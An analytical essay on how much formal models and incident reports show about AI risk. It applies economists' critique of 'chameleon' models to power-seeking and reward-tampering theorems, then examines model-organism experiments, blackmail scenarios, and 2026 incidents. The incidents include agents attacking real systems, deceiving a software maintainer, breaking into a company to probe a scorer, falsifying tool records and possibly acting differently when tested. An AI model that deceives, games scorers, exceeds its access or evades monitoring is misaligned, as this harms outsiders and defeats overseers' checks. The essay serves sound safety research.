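The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has long defended economists against the complaint that their assumptions are unrealistic. In *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2007), she compares it to criticising Galileo for rolling balls down a plane made as frictionless as possible. Reducing friction made it easier to see what gravity does. But she thinks other unrealistic assumptions can be totally misleading, and that economists may find these hard to avoid.

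Cartwright (2009), in *If no capacities then no credible worlds*, traces the difficulty to economists having few basic principles. To derive anything interesting, they must add many assumptions about how the imaginary economy is organised. The conclusion then depends on features that real economies lack, and she calls any inference from the model to a real situation "a bad bet".

In *The Limits of Exact Science* (1999), Cartwright uses as an example Christopher Pissarides's model of why unemployment persists. In the model, people lose skills while they are out of work, so employers create fewer jobs and unemployment continues. The model assumes that each worker spends exactly two periods in the job market, that every job ends after one period, and that a fixed bargaining rule sets wages. The chance of finding a job then depends on the chance in the previous period only if unemployed workers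 lose skills. Cartwright stresses how finely Pissarides has to tune the details to get even this result, though later in his paper he does relax one assumption, that all workers search for jobs in the same way.

Alignment theorists are in a similar position. Their main general principle is that agents maximise something, but very little follows from it until someone specifies the environment and the goal.

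### How a model becomes a chameleon

Pfleiderer uses the term "bookshelf model" for a model that shows only that certain results follow from certain assumptions, so strange assumptions are acceptable. He argues that anyone who uses such a model to explain the world or recommend a policy should first filter it by asking whether its assumptions fit what we already know and whether it omits anything important. He calls a model a "chameleon" when people use it to make claims about the world but defend it as mere theory when someone questions its assumptions.

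Pfleiderer describes how this happens in a passage that Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes as the essence of Pfleiderer's paper. An author, Q, derives X from some assumptions. Others write "Q shows that X", leaving out the assumptions, and some readers start to treat X as a plausible statement about the world. When a sceptic objects, supporters reply that all models are unrealistic, or that X is "innocent until proven guilty".

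One of Pfleiderer's examples is Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz's 2012 paper "Why High Leverage Is Optimal for Banks". Their model leaves out taxes, deposit insurance and conflicts of interest between managers and owners, and in its main version bank assets carry no risk. The model implies that banks should fund themselves entirely with deposits. Pfleiderer responds with an imaginary paper on why high alcohol consumption is optimal for humans, which leaves out liver disease and drunk driving and concludes that people should drink during all their waking hours. *The Economist* reported DeAngelo and Stulz's result in 2013, in an article arguing that forcing banks to hold more capital is not always wise.

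Pfleiderer also applies the filter to a model by Douglas Diamond and Raghuram Rajan, in which bank managers cannot extort money by threatening to stop work, because nervous depositors would withdraw their funds. He points out that JP Morgan lost $6.2 billion on bad trades in 2012 without a run on the bank, so its chief executive could have demanded a bonus of that size without causing a run. The chief executive made no such demand, so something other than the fear of a run must have stopped him. Pfleiderer objects to people who cite the model as evidence about modern banks, but he does not blame Diamond and Rajan, who presented their work as theory.

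Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply that economists should test doubtful models rigorously against data instead of rejecting them beforehand. Pfleiderer anticipated this reply, reporting that most people just rolled their eyes when he asked how they would test whether short-term debt disciplines bank managers. In alignment, the better approach depends on which system a claim is about. Researchers can train a small agent and see what it does, but they cannot test a machine that does not exist yet, so a claim about one has to rely more on the filter.

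Alignment researchers can also turn a theorem into a chameleon by drawing real-world conclusions from it without checking that it supports them. Some may cite Skalse and colleagues' theorem as proof that learned rewards cannot be "safely optimized", but the theorem does not establish what an optimiser would do. Citing Turner and colleagues' conjecture about accumulating resources as if it were a theorem is the same kind of mistake.

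### What the standard reply answers

The standard reply to the charge is that every valid deduction contains its conclusion in its premises. If that were a fault, all of mathematics would have it. A deduction is still informative if the connection was not obvious beforehand. Nobody could see from Schelling's rule about neighbours, for example, that an average of four-fifths of them would end up alike. According to an essay published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, formal models also let people follow longer chains of reasoning without getting confused, and often make it easier to see how strong an argument's assumptions are.

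This reply answers the crude version of the charge, but it does not justify a circular theorem. Turner published his early result before two colleagues noticed that it was circular, so the circularity was not obvious either. To be informative, a theorem also needs premises that people can check without already knowing the conclusion.

The reply partly answers the complaint that the modeller picked the assumptions. A surprising connection is worth knowing however somebody found it, but it gives no reason to think the assumptions are true. The reply does not answer the complaints about idealisations and chameleons, which accept the deduction but question whether it applies to anything real.

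### Nothing from nothing

Under the heading "Nothing from nothing", Thorstad concludes from Gallow's work and his own that we cannot show that artificial agents will seek power in any problematic sense without more substantive premises about what they are like and what they want. He thinks many authors have treated the argument for dangerous power-seeking as if it required almost no assumptions about what the agents are like.

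If an argument is meant to cover agents with any goals, it must also cover an agent that values being shut down above everything else. Excluding that agent, or calling it unlikely, requires a premise about how agents get their goals. Giving equal weight to every permutation of a reward function doesn't avoid such a premise if someone uses the resulting count to predict what engineers will build. The equal weights are then a strong claim about training.

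Thorstad suggests that the missing premises concern a system's architecture, its capacity to learn and its training environment. He illustrates the first with a story by Stuart Russell, in which a machine with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad gave the language model GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider doing this, and it refused, giving moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what a capable system would do if it had the means, since describing the right action is much easier than reliably taking it. But it shows that Russell's story needs a premise about how the machine interprets its instructions or what it cares about.

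Optimists likewise cannot conclude that an agent will be harmless if they know nothing about its goals or training.

### Removing one assumption at a time

Three tests help show which complaints apply to a given model. The simplest is to remove each assumption in turn and see whether the result still holds. Morgan and Knuuttila (2008), in *Models and Modelling in Economics*, describe how the philosopher Daniel Hausman did this informally with Paul Samuelson's overlapping generations model. He found that some of its stranger idealisations were critical to its results.

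The fork with three rooms, from the power-seeking theorems, assumes that shutdown is permanent. Suppose instead that operators restart the agent after one step and it continues from the junction. If *m* is the reward of the best room and *O* is the reward of Off, going straight to the junction gains the agent

(γ²*m* − γ*O*)/(1 − γ) if shutdown is permanent,

γ²*m* − γ*O* if it lasts one step.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of 1 to 4, the agent avoids Off for 18 of the 24 reward functions in both cases. But the most it can gain by doing so falls from 293 points to less than 3, so a 3-point penalty for avoiding Off would stop it. The theorem's count stays the same because it depends only on which option is better, not on how much better it is.

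In the model where a recommendation system maximises engagement alone, the collapse in true utility depends on a trade-off between engagement and well-being, and on well-being being able to fall without limit. If engagement could rise without using up any well-being, true utility would climb from −4.25 towards −0.25. The collapse would also disappear if well-being could not fall very far. The model also assumes that well-being matters more as it becomes scarce, but the collapse does not depend on this. If every unit of well-being were worth the same, true utility would fall more slowly but still without limit, because extra engagement would add less and less.

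Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent uses its delusion box at the latest when its confidence that it has one exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is what honest work earns. This assumes that nobody reacts. Suppose operators notice with probability *c* and switch the agent off, so that it earns nothing. The threshold becomes

1/(2 − *r* − *c*).

If honest work earns 0.5, a 25% chance of detection raises the threshold from 67% to 80%. If the chance of detection is 50%, even an agent that is certain it has a box does just as well by working honestly. Tampering is then the better choice only if the agent can keep the operators from noticing or stopping it, which is why Cohen and colleagues need assumptions about an advanced agent's power over people.

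### Reaching a harmless conclusion by the same method

A second test is whether the same method could just as easily produce a harmless conclusion. If it could, the harmful conclusion may only reflect what the modeller chose to put in. But almost any model will give a harmless result after enough changes, so it matters which changes are needed.

The fork does badly on this test. Thorstad's Dreamland reverses its result merely because the modeller has divided idleness into more states.

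For the recommendation system, suppose that unhappy people stop using the site, so that engagement *x* cannot exceed well-being *y*. The limit on resources, *x* + *y* ≤ 0, still holds. A system that maximises engagement alone now stops at *x* = *y* = 0, with a true utility of −2, which is the best any system could achieve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not cover this case, because its attributes only compete for resources. The harmless conclusion requires a new assumption about users, which a company could check against its own data. The model therefore does better than the fork, because its result changes only when the facts it describes change.

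Ring and Orseau included a version of this test in their paper. They gave the same box to a knowledge-seeking agent, which has no reason to rely on it. The agents differed only in what they maximise, the factor Ring and Orseau hold responsible for the misbehaviour, so the harmless case supports their explanation.

### Asking a sceptic beforehand

The remaining test is whether an informed sceptic would have accepted the assumptions before seeing the result. This is hard to apply now, because the results are well known and people who dislike a conclusion tend to become stricter about its premises. A rough substitute is to ask whether people already used an assumption for other purposes. For reasons unrelated to off switches, textbooks describe reinforcement-learning agents as maximising expected discounted reward, so nobody invented that assumption to make machines look dangerous. This answers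 the charge of picking assumptions to suit the conclusion, but it does not show that trained networks maximise reward.

Whether the result should change a sceptic's mind depends on whether the sceptic accepts its assumptions. Someone who suspects, as Yann LeCun does, that stories about defiant machines attribute human drives to them could accept the result's assumptions, because the agent has no drives beyond its reward. The result should then change their mind about whether such drives are necessary. Thorstad would not accept that equal weights on permutations describe how agents get their values, so he has no reason to change his view of what trained agents will do.

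Economists would readily accept that well-being matters more as it becomes scarce, since they make similar assumptions about most goods. They would be more likely to question whether a website can reduce its users' well-being without limit while people keep using it.

Turner is an informed sceptic about the delusion box. He accepts the deduction but doubts that training produces agents like AIXI, and no change to the proof could settle that question.

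## Engineered demonstrations, real incidents and measured rates

Researchers have to look at trained systems to find out whether training produces agents like those in the theorems. Even one trained network that misbehaves shows that training can produce such an agent, as A2C did on a small scale in the warehouse. Researchers have since engineered failures in language models, and in 2026 they could also study failures that nobody had engineered.

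### Model organisms

Biologists breed fruit flies and mice with particular defects so that they can study those defects. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a similar approach for AI: building models that deceive their trainers or exploit their reward. At the time, there was almost no strong evidence about such failures in real systems.

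In one of the proposed experiments, researchers prompt a language model to pursue a bad goal, such as telling users that the AI hates them, while training it to be helpful and harmless. Labels in the text indicate whether the model is in training or in use. After training, the researchers switch the label to see whether the model pursues the bad goal. If it does, they repeat the experiment, removing first the prompt and then the labels, so that the model has to infer from other clues whether it is still in training.

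According to the proposal, the more researchers steer a model, the more likely they are to produce an existence proof, but the less they learn about how the failure would emerge in ordinary training. The proposal distinguishes four degrees of realism.

| How the behaviour arises | What a success establishes |
|---|---|
| Researchers train or prompt the model to misbehave | The model is capable of the behaviour |
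| The training makes the failure unusually likely, for example because a flaw in the reward is easy to find | The behaviour can arise in special circumstances |
| The training resembles that of ordinary assistants | Normal training can produce the behaviour |
| The training is designed to discourage the behaviour | The behaviour can survive attempts to prevent it |

In the first row, the researchers asked for the behaviour, but a success still shows that a kind of network people already build can carry out the policy. No theorem about AIXI can show that. A success also gives engineers something to test their remedies on.

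Failed attempts are also informative. The researchers propose judging how distant a failure is by how much unrealistic steering is needed to produce it. If ordinary safety training removed the deception from every model built to deceive, that would suggest such deception is unlikely in practice, although they did not expect this result.

Even a success in the third row comes from particular training runs. To show that a method probably produces a misbehaving system, researchers have to repeat the training and count how many runs produce one.

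### Lessons from talking apes

In the 1970s, many researchers believed they were teaching apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

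In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, risks repeating these mistakes. They say the research relies on anecdotes, often lacks controls, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in terms of human beliefs and desires.

In one experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee over an affair. The scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. The experiment therefore showed that the model was capable of blackmail, but revealed little about its propensity, meaning how readily it would try blackmail in less contrived circumstances.

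They also suggest changing the cover story. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down might waver just as much if someone told it to recommend one dessert and also told it that another was better. If so, people may take the wavering over shutdown as a sign of danger when the experiment has only measured how the model handles conflicting instructions in general.

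These criticisms leave most of the existence claims intact. Summerfield and colleagues quote a team whose model made an illegal trade and then lied about it. The team called the result an existence proof and declined to draw conclusions about how likely the behaviour was. Others misuse such a result when they cite it as evidence of what models tend to do, which is how Pfleiderer's chameleons arise.

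One reply is that when a failure could be catastrophic, it is worth knowing it is possible before anyone can measure how often it happens. Summerfield and colleagues could accept this, since they say they take the risks seriously. A year later, their employer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), replied more directly to the complaint about contrived scenarios.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* reports that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and to deceive the project's maintainer. A human reviewer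 rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody designed this scenario to tempt a model into deceiving people, and AISI reports that it never instructed the agent to deceive. The objection about contrived stories is therefore much weaker here. It still partly applies, because the task was to break into a network, some instructions were faulty, and the models ran without the protections that ordinary users get.

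Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor, whose performance as a villain reveals little about how he behaves offstage. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in simulated replications that its justifications for this were invalid. They recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for safety, because the maintainer was a real person whatever role the model was playing.

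AISI claims only that the behaviour is "possible, sustained, and new", and says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. The counts show why a single percentage would not be enough.

| Runs counted | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

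The 8% depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model. If the seven models were weighted equally, the average would be 3.4%, with no change in any model's behaviour. Counting reward functions in the power-seeking theorems raises the same weighting issue.

The rate also depends on where one starts counting. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the most serious run from a particular point in its transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. These rates apply only to runs that reach that point. If one run in 40 did so, an 83% rate there would add about 2 percentage points to the rate for whole runs. The replays are useful for comparing models in the same situation, but they do not measure how often a model gets into it.

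Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four other occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe, a rate of about one incident in 120 million transcripts. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to gain such access. Anthropic had found three of the four incidents in an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests where it thought the model could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. Neither rate is comparable with AISI's 21%, which also counts less serious actions.

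Rates are also hard to compare between models. Anthropic warns on its Alignment Science Blog that they may differ partly because researchers have not found the version of a set-up most likely to make each model fail. If researchers refined a scenario on one model, that model could look worse than another that would fail just as often in a slightly different scenario.

### What a clean record shows

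Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each of 300 independent trials. The chance that it never fails is

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>.

If the failure rate *p* is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is about 4.9%, and it is lower for any higher rate. A run of 300 trials with no failures therefore puts an upper bound of about 1% on the rate, with 95% confidence. For *n* trials with no failures, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

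Finding no failures in testing does not show that the failure rate is zero. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 74% chance of passing 300 trials in a row. If people gave it a million similar tasks a day, it would fail about 1,000 of them.

The five models with no incidents at AISI averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model as prone to unsanctioned action as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of no incidents in nine runs. The lack of incidents is therefore only weak evidence that any one of them is safer than Mythos 5.

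The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often are not. At AISI, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Repeating the same tests can also make trials dependent. If 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the system fails, there are effectively only 30 trials and the bound rises to almost 10%.

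The bound on the failure rate also depends on how many failures the monitors catch. If they catch only half, observing no failures in 300 trials bounds the true rate at about 2%, not 1%. This is a practical concern, since Anthropic's first scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

Even with independent trials and perfect monitoring, the bound applies only to the kind of situation that was tested. If a system always failed in one situation that made up one in 10,000 of its real tasks, researchers who drew 300 tests at random from those tasks would have a 97% chance of missing that situation. If they left it out of the tests, no number of trials would reveal the failure.

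A model that can recognise a test makes this worse, because it may behave differently in real use. AISI calls this an important limitation of its sabotage tests. It also makes the apparent improvement since Mythos 5 harder to interpret. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of Anthropic's simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped newer models improve, while AISI cannot rule out that they were cautious because they recognised the evaluation. More runs of the same test would give a more precise rate, but to settle this question researchers would need tests that the models cannot tell apart from real work.

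### Why the agents attacked

Incident counts do not show why the incidents happened. In another case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

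At least two motives could explain the attack. The agents might have wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, or to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The second explanation fits the evidence better. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and they had found a way to generate the expected answers. They wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand the scorer.

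As far as METR knows, the scorer did not make this check, so part of the explanation is a mistake in the agents' reasoning. Nobody could have derived that mistake from a correct description of the agents' environment or from a theorem about optimal agents.

The incident also bears on the dispute over whether trained agents aim at reward. An agent that cared only about solving its task would gain nothing by faking a solution to a task it considered impossible. In this respect, the agents resembled those in the formal models of tampering more than they resembled Turner's rubbish collector. But some also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the others. An agent that maximised only its own score would do this only if it had little chance of passing anyway. Some of them did have little chance, but METR also found a general inclination to help "peers". A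 single motive doesn't seem to account for everything they did.

This is a how-actually explanation, and it can be no more reliable than the records behind it. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and describes those agents as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that the agents had falsified, although METR saw only small-scale tests of this. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, so they could not change one circumstance at a time and see whether it still attacked. Summerfield and colleagues point out that researchers dispute whether a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produces its actions.

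Järviniemi and colleagues could run such experiments on Mythos 5. If the model attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, it should stop when it recognises that they are real. But it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. This counts against the explanation that it simply mistook reality for a game, although its answer to a direct question may not reflect what guides its actions during a task. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

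Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to both incidents, but they are not the whole cause. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried a prohibited route in 7 of the 10 runs where faulty instructions had put the intended solution off limits. But AISI notes that in some runs an agent took unsanctioned action despite having the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

None of this explains why training produced models that respond to obstacles in this way. METR did not investigate this, and The Decoder reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. The cause matters for prevention because repairing the broken tasks would remove one trigger, but if training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles by any means, they would probably do the same with other obstacles.

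The incidents show that AI agents have attacked outsiders without authorisation, so another demonstration would add little unless it helped to establish how often such attacks happen, how much harm they do or what causes them. The amount of harm is especially uncertain. AISI found no lasting damage, but it says that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant, and METR did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse. The incidents also do not show whether training already produces agents with lasting goals of their own, since AISI attributes its agents' actions to persistence in the task it had set them.

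## Existence proofs of safe behaviour and the symmetry argument

Alongside the proofs of possible misbehaviour, alignment theory contains proofs of possible safe behaviour. In the off-switch game, a robot defers to a rational human. Thornley and Nayebi have designed agents that accept shutdown under stated conditions, and some imperfect proxy rewards are unhackable on a finite set of policies. One could argue that the two kinds of proof cancel out. The following version of that argument is a reconstruction:

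1. Some theorems describe a capable agent that misbehaves, and others describe a capable agent that behaves safely.
2. Both kinds concern idealised agents, and neither shows which agents people will build.
3. So if a proof of possible misbehaviour is evidence of danger, a proof of possible safe behaviour is equal evidence of safety.
4. Equal evidence on both sides leaves our estimate of the danger where it was.

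The argument is weak if the safe agent is useless. An agent that never does anything is safe, but this is as trivial as the fact that, for any given harm, some reward function makes it optimal. The strongest form of the argument needs a proof that an agent can do useful work and stay safe even though its designers got its objective wrong.

### Sampling from the best one per cent

Jessica Taylor gave such a proof in 2016 for an agent she called a quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, describes the idea. The designers choose a distribution over actions that they trust, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. The agent ranks these actions by its own, possibly flawed, utility function, keeps the best fraction *q* and picks one at random. With *q* = 1 it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches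 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions the person might take.

Suppose each action *a* has a cost *c*(*a*), never negative, that the utility function leaves out. Let *D*(*a*) be the action's probability under the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding all but a fraction *q* of the distribution multiplies the probability of any remaining action by at most 1/*q*, so

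*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. If *q* is 0.01 and the trusted distribution's expected cost is 0.0001, the quantilizer's is at most 0.01.

It can reach this limit. Suppose the trusted distribution contains 10,000 equally likely actions, one of which is a disaster with a cost of 1. If the flawed utility function ranks the disaster among the best 100 actions, the quantilizer picks it one time in 100. If the function ranks the disaster first, a maximiser picks it every time.

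The designers do not need to know which action is the disaster. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy offers a better guarantee when the costs could lie anywhere. In the worst case, the whole cost falls on the action whose probability the strategy raises most relative to the trusted distribution. To keep the factor at 100, a strategy must never take any action more than 100 times as often as the trusted distribution does. The quantilizer scores highest among the strategies that respect this cap, because it takes the best-ranked actions as often as the cap allows.

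The theorem applies to the warehouse from the first section. If the people whose routes the agent copies step on the button once in 1,000 trips, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 steps on it at most once in ten trips. This example differs from the proof of misbehaviour only in how the agent chooses, since the floor and the reward are the same.

The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the assumption that hidden losses are never negative. Suppose the trusted distribution takes one action 1% of the time with a hidden loss of 100, and another 1% of the time with a hidden gain of 100. Its average hidden loss is zero, but a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% and ranks the first action highest takes that action every time and loses 100. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

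The guarantee also covers only a single choice. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games. For example, suppose a disaster requires two unusual steps in a row, each of which the trusted distribution takes 1% of the time. People cause it once in 10,000 attempts, but an agent that quantilizes each step separately, and ranks both steps highest, causes it every time. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps restores the limit of 0.01 on the probability of disaster.

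Safety also limits what the agent can achieve. If only one trusted action in a million would cure a disease, *q* must be about a millionth for the agent to take that action reliably. A base cost of 0.0001 then gives a bound of 100, which offers no protection when the worst possible cost is 1.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In a pinball game, the maximiser scored points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers by the designer's measure on all three tasks, but only one quantilizer, on a task with a hopping robot, clearly beat plain imitation. The theorem's guarantee applied only to the pinball game, where the quantilizers did slightly worse than imitation.

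### Humans as examples for both sides

People are the only general intelligences anyone has observed. Most adults never seriously harm anyone, but some become murderers or dictators. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment*, a summary of a philosophical study, suggests that the capacities needed for general intelligence may inherently lead to behaviour that diverges from human norms. Ordinary law-abiding people would be counterexamples to the stronger claim that these capacities must do so. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists the opposite view, that very high intelligence is effectively incompatible with immoral goals. A clever tyrant is evidence against this view, although its defenders could say that no human has been intelligent enough to test it.

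Neither example carries over easily to machines. People have roughly similar abilities and need one another for food and protection, so their good behaviour may partly reflect weakness. A dictator needs most of his subjects alive, but a machine might not need anyone. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) adds that such machines would differ so much from us in what they can do and perceive that we would probably lack a shared framework for agreeing on values.

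People also disagree about whether humans are an example of alignment or misalignment. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* treats evolution as an optimiser whose objective is copying genes, and counts humans as an enormous success because there are so many of them. Others judge by what people want rather than by the result so far, and count humans as a failure because people knowingly act against that objective when they use contraception. Both descriptions of this history are correct, so the example cannot settle whether an optimiser's products will share its objective.

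### What each proof refutes

If *M*(*a*) means "agent *a* misbehaves", the two proofs establish ∃*a* *M*(*a*) and ∃*a* ¬*M*(*a*). These statements can both be true, so neither proof refutes the other. The symmetry holds to the extent that each proof refutes a universal claim, the first that every agent is safe and the second that every agent misbehaves.

An existence proof of safe behaviour can refute only claims that apply to the agent in the proof. The quantilizer refutes the claim that any agent with an imperfect objective and something useful to do will press the button whenever that raises its score. It does not contradict the narrower theorem that every reward-maximiser on the warehouse floor presses the button, because it is not a maximiser.

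The third step of the argument wrongly treats the evidence as equal. A possibility proof changes someone's beliefs only to the extent that they doubted the possibility, as the earlier probability calculation showed. Someone who thought that only a survival drive leads to shutdown avoidance learns more from the warehouse example, while an engineer who thought that every flawed objective leads to disaster learns more from the quantilizer.

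### Whether safety is harder to achieve

How much more weight an example of danger deserves than an example of safety depends on whether people can recover from a failure. Many people give danger more weight because one failure may be enough for a disaster, while safety has to hold every time. If an agent ran a 1% risk of disaster on each of 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that detection is more important than prevention and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. A human reviewer stopped the most serious attack in AISI's tests, but whether people could stop a much more capable system depends on their defences, which neither kind of proof describes.

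Developers must also want to use a safe design, and training must be able to produce it. A quantilizer never scores higher on its utility function than a maximiser of that function, so a company that trusts the function has a reason to prefer the maximiser. The training requirement applies equally to dangerous agents. Commercial pressure can also favour safety, since customers do not want software that attacks their suppliers. But this pressure removes only the failures that people notice, so an agent that conceals its failures keeps some advantage.

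Developers could test what training produces instead of arguing from existence proofs. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) proposes that they guess which properties of training lead to signs of scheming, test those guesses in settings where the signs are easy to spot, and then avoid those properties when training a model.

The asymmetry with the best support from theory is that optimisation selects for flaws in the objective, so a flaw that would hardly matter in a cautious agent can decide what a maximiser does. In the example with 10,000 actions, the disaster has a probability of 0.0001 under the trusted distribution and up to 0.01 under the quantilizer, but it is certain under a maximiser if the flawed utility function ranks it first. Optimisation does not similarly favour safe actions unless the objective already rewards them.

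This holds only if the agent searches hard and the flaw scores well, and even then the result may be useless rather than dangerous. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital system that generates plans with a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. They expect more search to produce plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre repeatedly and never operating. They do not expect plans to hack the server or blackmail the management, because nothing in the classifier's training on ordinary medical records would lead it to give such plans extreme scores.

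Another proposal is to break the tie by assigning the burden of proof. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, offer no falsifiable theory. Defenders of a precautionary approach reply that a company should have to show that a system is safe before releasing it. The two demands are compatible, because the first applies to a prediction and the second to a company that wants to impose a risk on other people. A burden of proof determines what happens when evidence is missing, but it does not make either existence proof stronger.

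### Counting possible schemers

Counting arguments are meant to break the tie by proportion. If far more of the agents that training could produce are dangerous than safe, that may be a reason to expect training to produce a dangerous one. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines a counting argument about scheming, by which he means performing well in training to gain power later.

If training rewards a model for collecting gold coins, a model that is not scheming does well only if it values gold coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. A schemer can value paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, since each of these gives it a reason to do well now and gain power later. More goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest success, so other things being equal, training should select a schemer.

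Carlsmith does not accept this inference as it stands. He compares its simplest form to arguing that nobody could build a car because most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, makes a similar comparison to the creationist argument that evolution could not have found a working protein because almost no possible protein works. These comparisons only partly fit Carlsmith's argument, which grants that training selects for good performance and counts only the models that perform well.

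Even among those, a small preference in training can outweigh a very large difference in the number of goals. Carlsmith imagines 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome these odds, and training a large model may take more than a million steps.

The result also depends on what we count. In another of his examples, Bob's city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob is equally likely to choose any restaurant, the chance that he eats Chinese food is 10 in 11. If he chooses a cuisine first and we don't know which he prefers, the chance is closer to one half. Individual goals are like the restaurants, but training may respond to the broader difference between schemers and other models, which is like the choice of cuisine.

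Carlsmith is persuaded instead by what he calls the hazy counting argument. It holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so without a good reason to think training will avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is unprincipled. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its own situation, and is trained with standard methods on long real-world tasks.

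### The same argument about memorising

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A neural network can fit its training data by learning the underlying pattern or by memorising the examples and doing anything at all on other inputs. There are far more ways to do the second, so by the same reasoning networks should almost never generalise.

They illustrate this with a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all 992 training problems right has more than 430 million digits, and almost none of these functions can add. Yet the network learned to solve problems it had not seen.

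This happened even though networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but close to chance on new data. Ordinary training passed near many such networks and reached one that was 98.5% accurate on new data.

The parody shows that "more numerous" does not imply "more likely", an inference that relies on giving every possibility equal weight. Belrose and Pope apply it to the hazy argument too, because people could also have pointed to the many ways to overfit. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising on its own in future systems is perhaps 0.1% or less.

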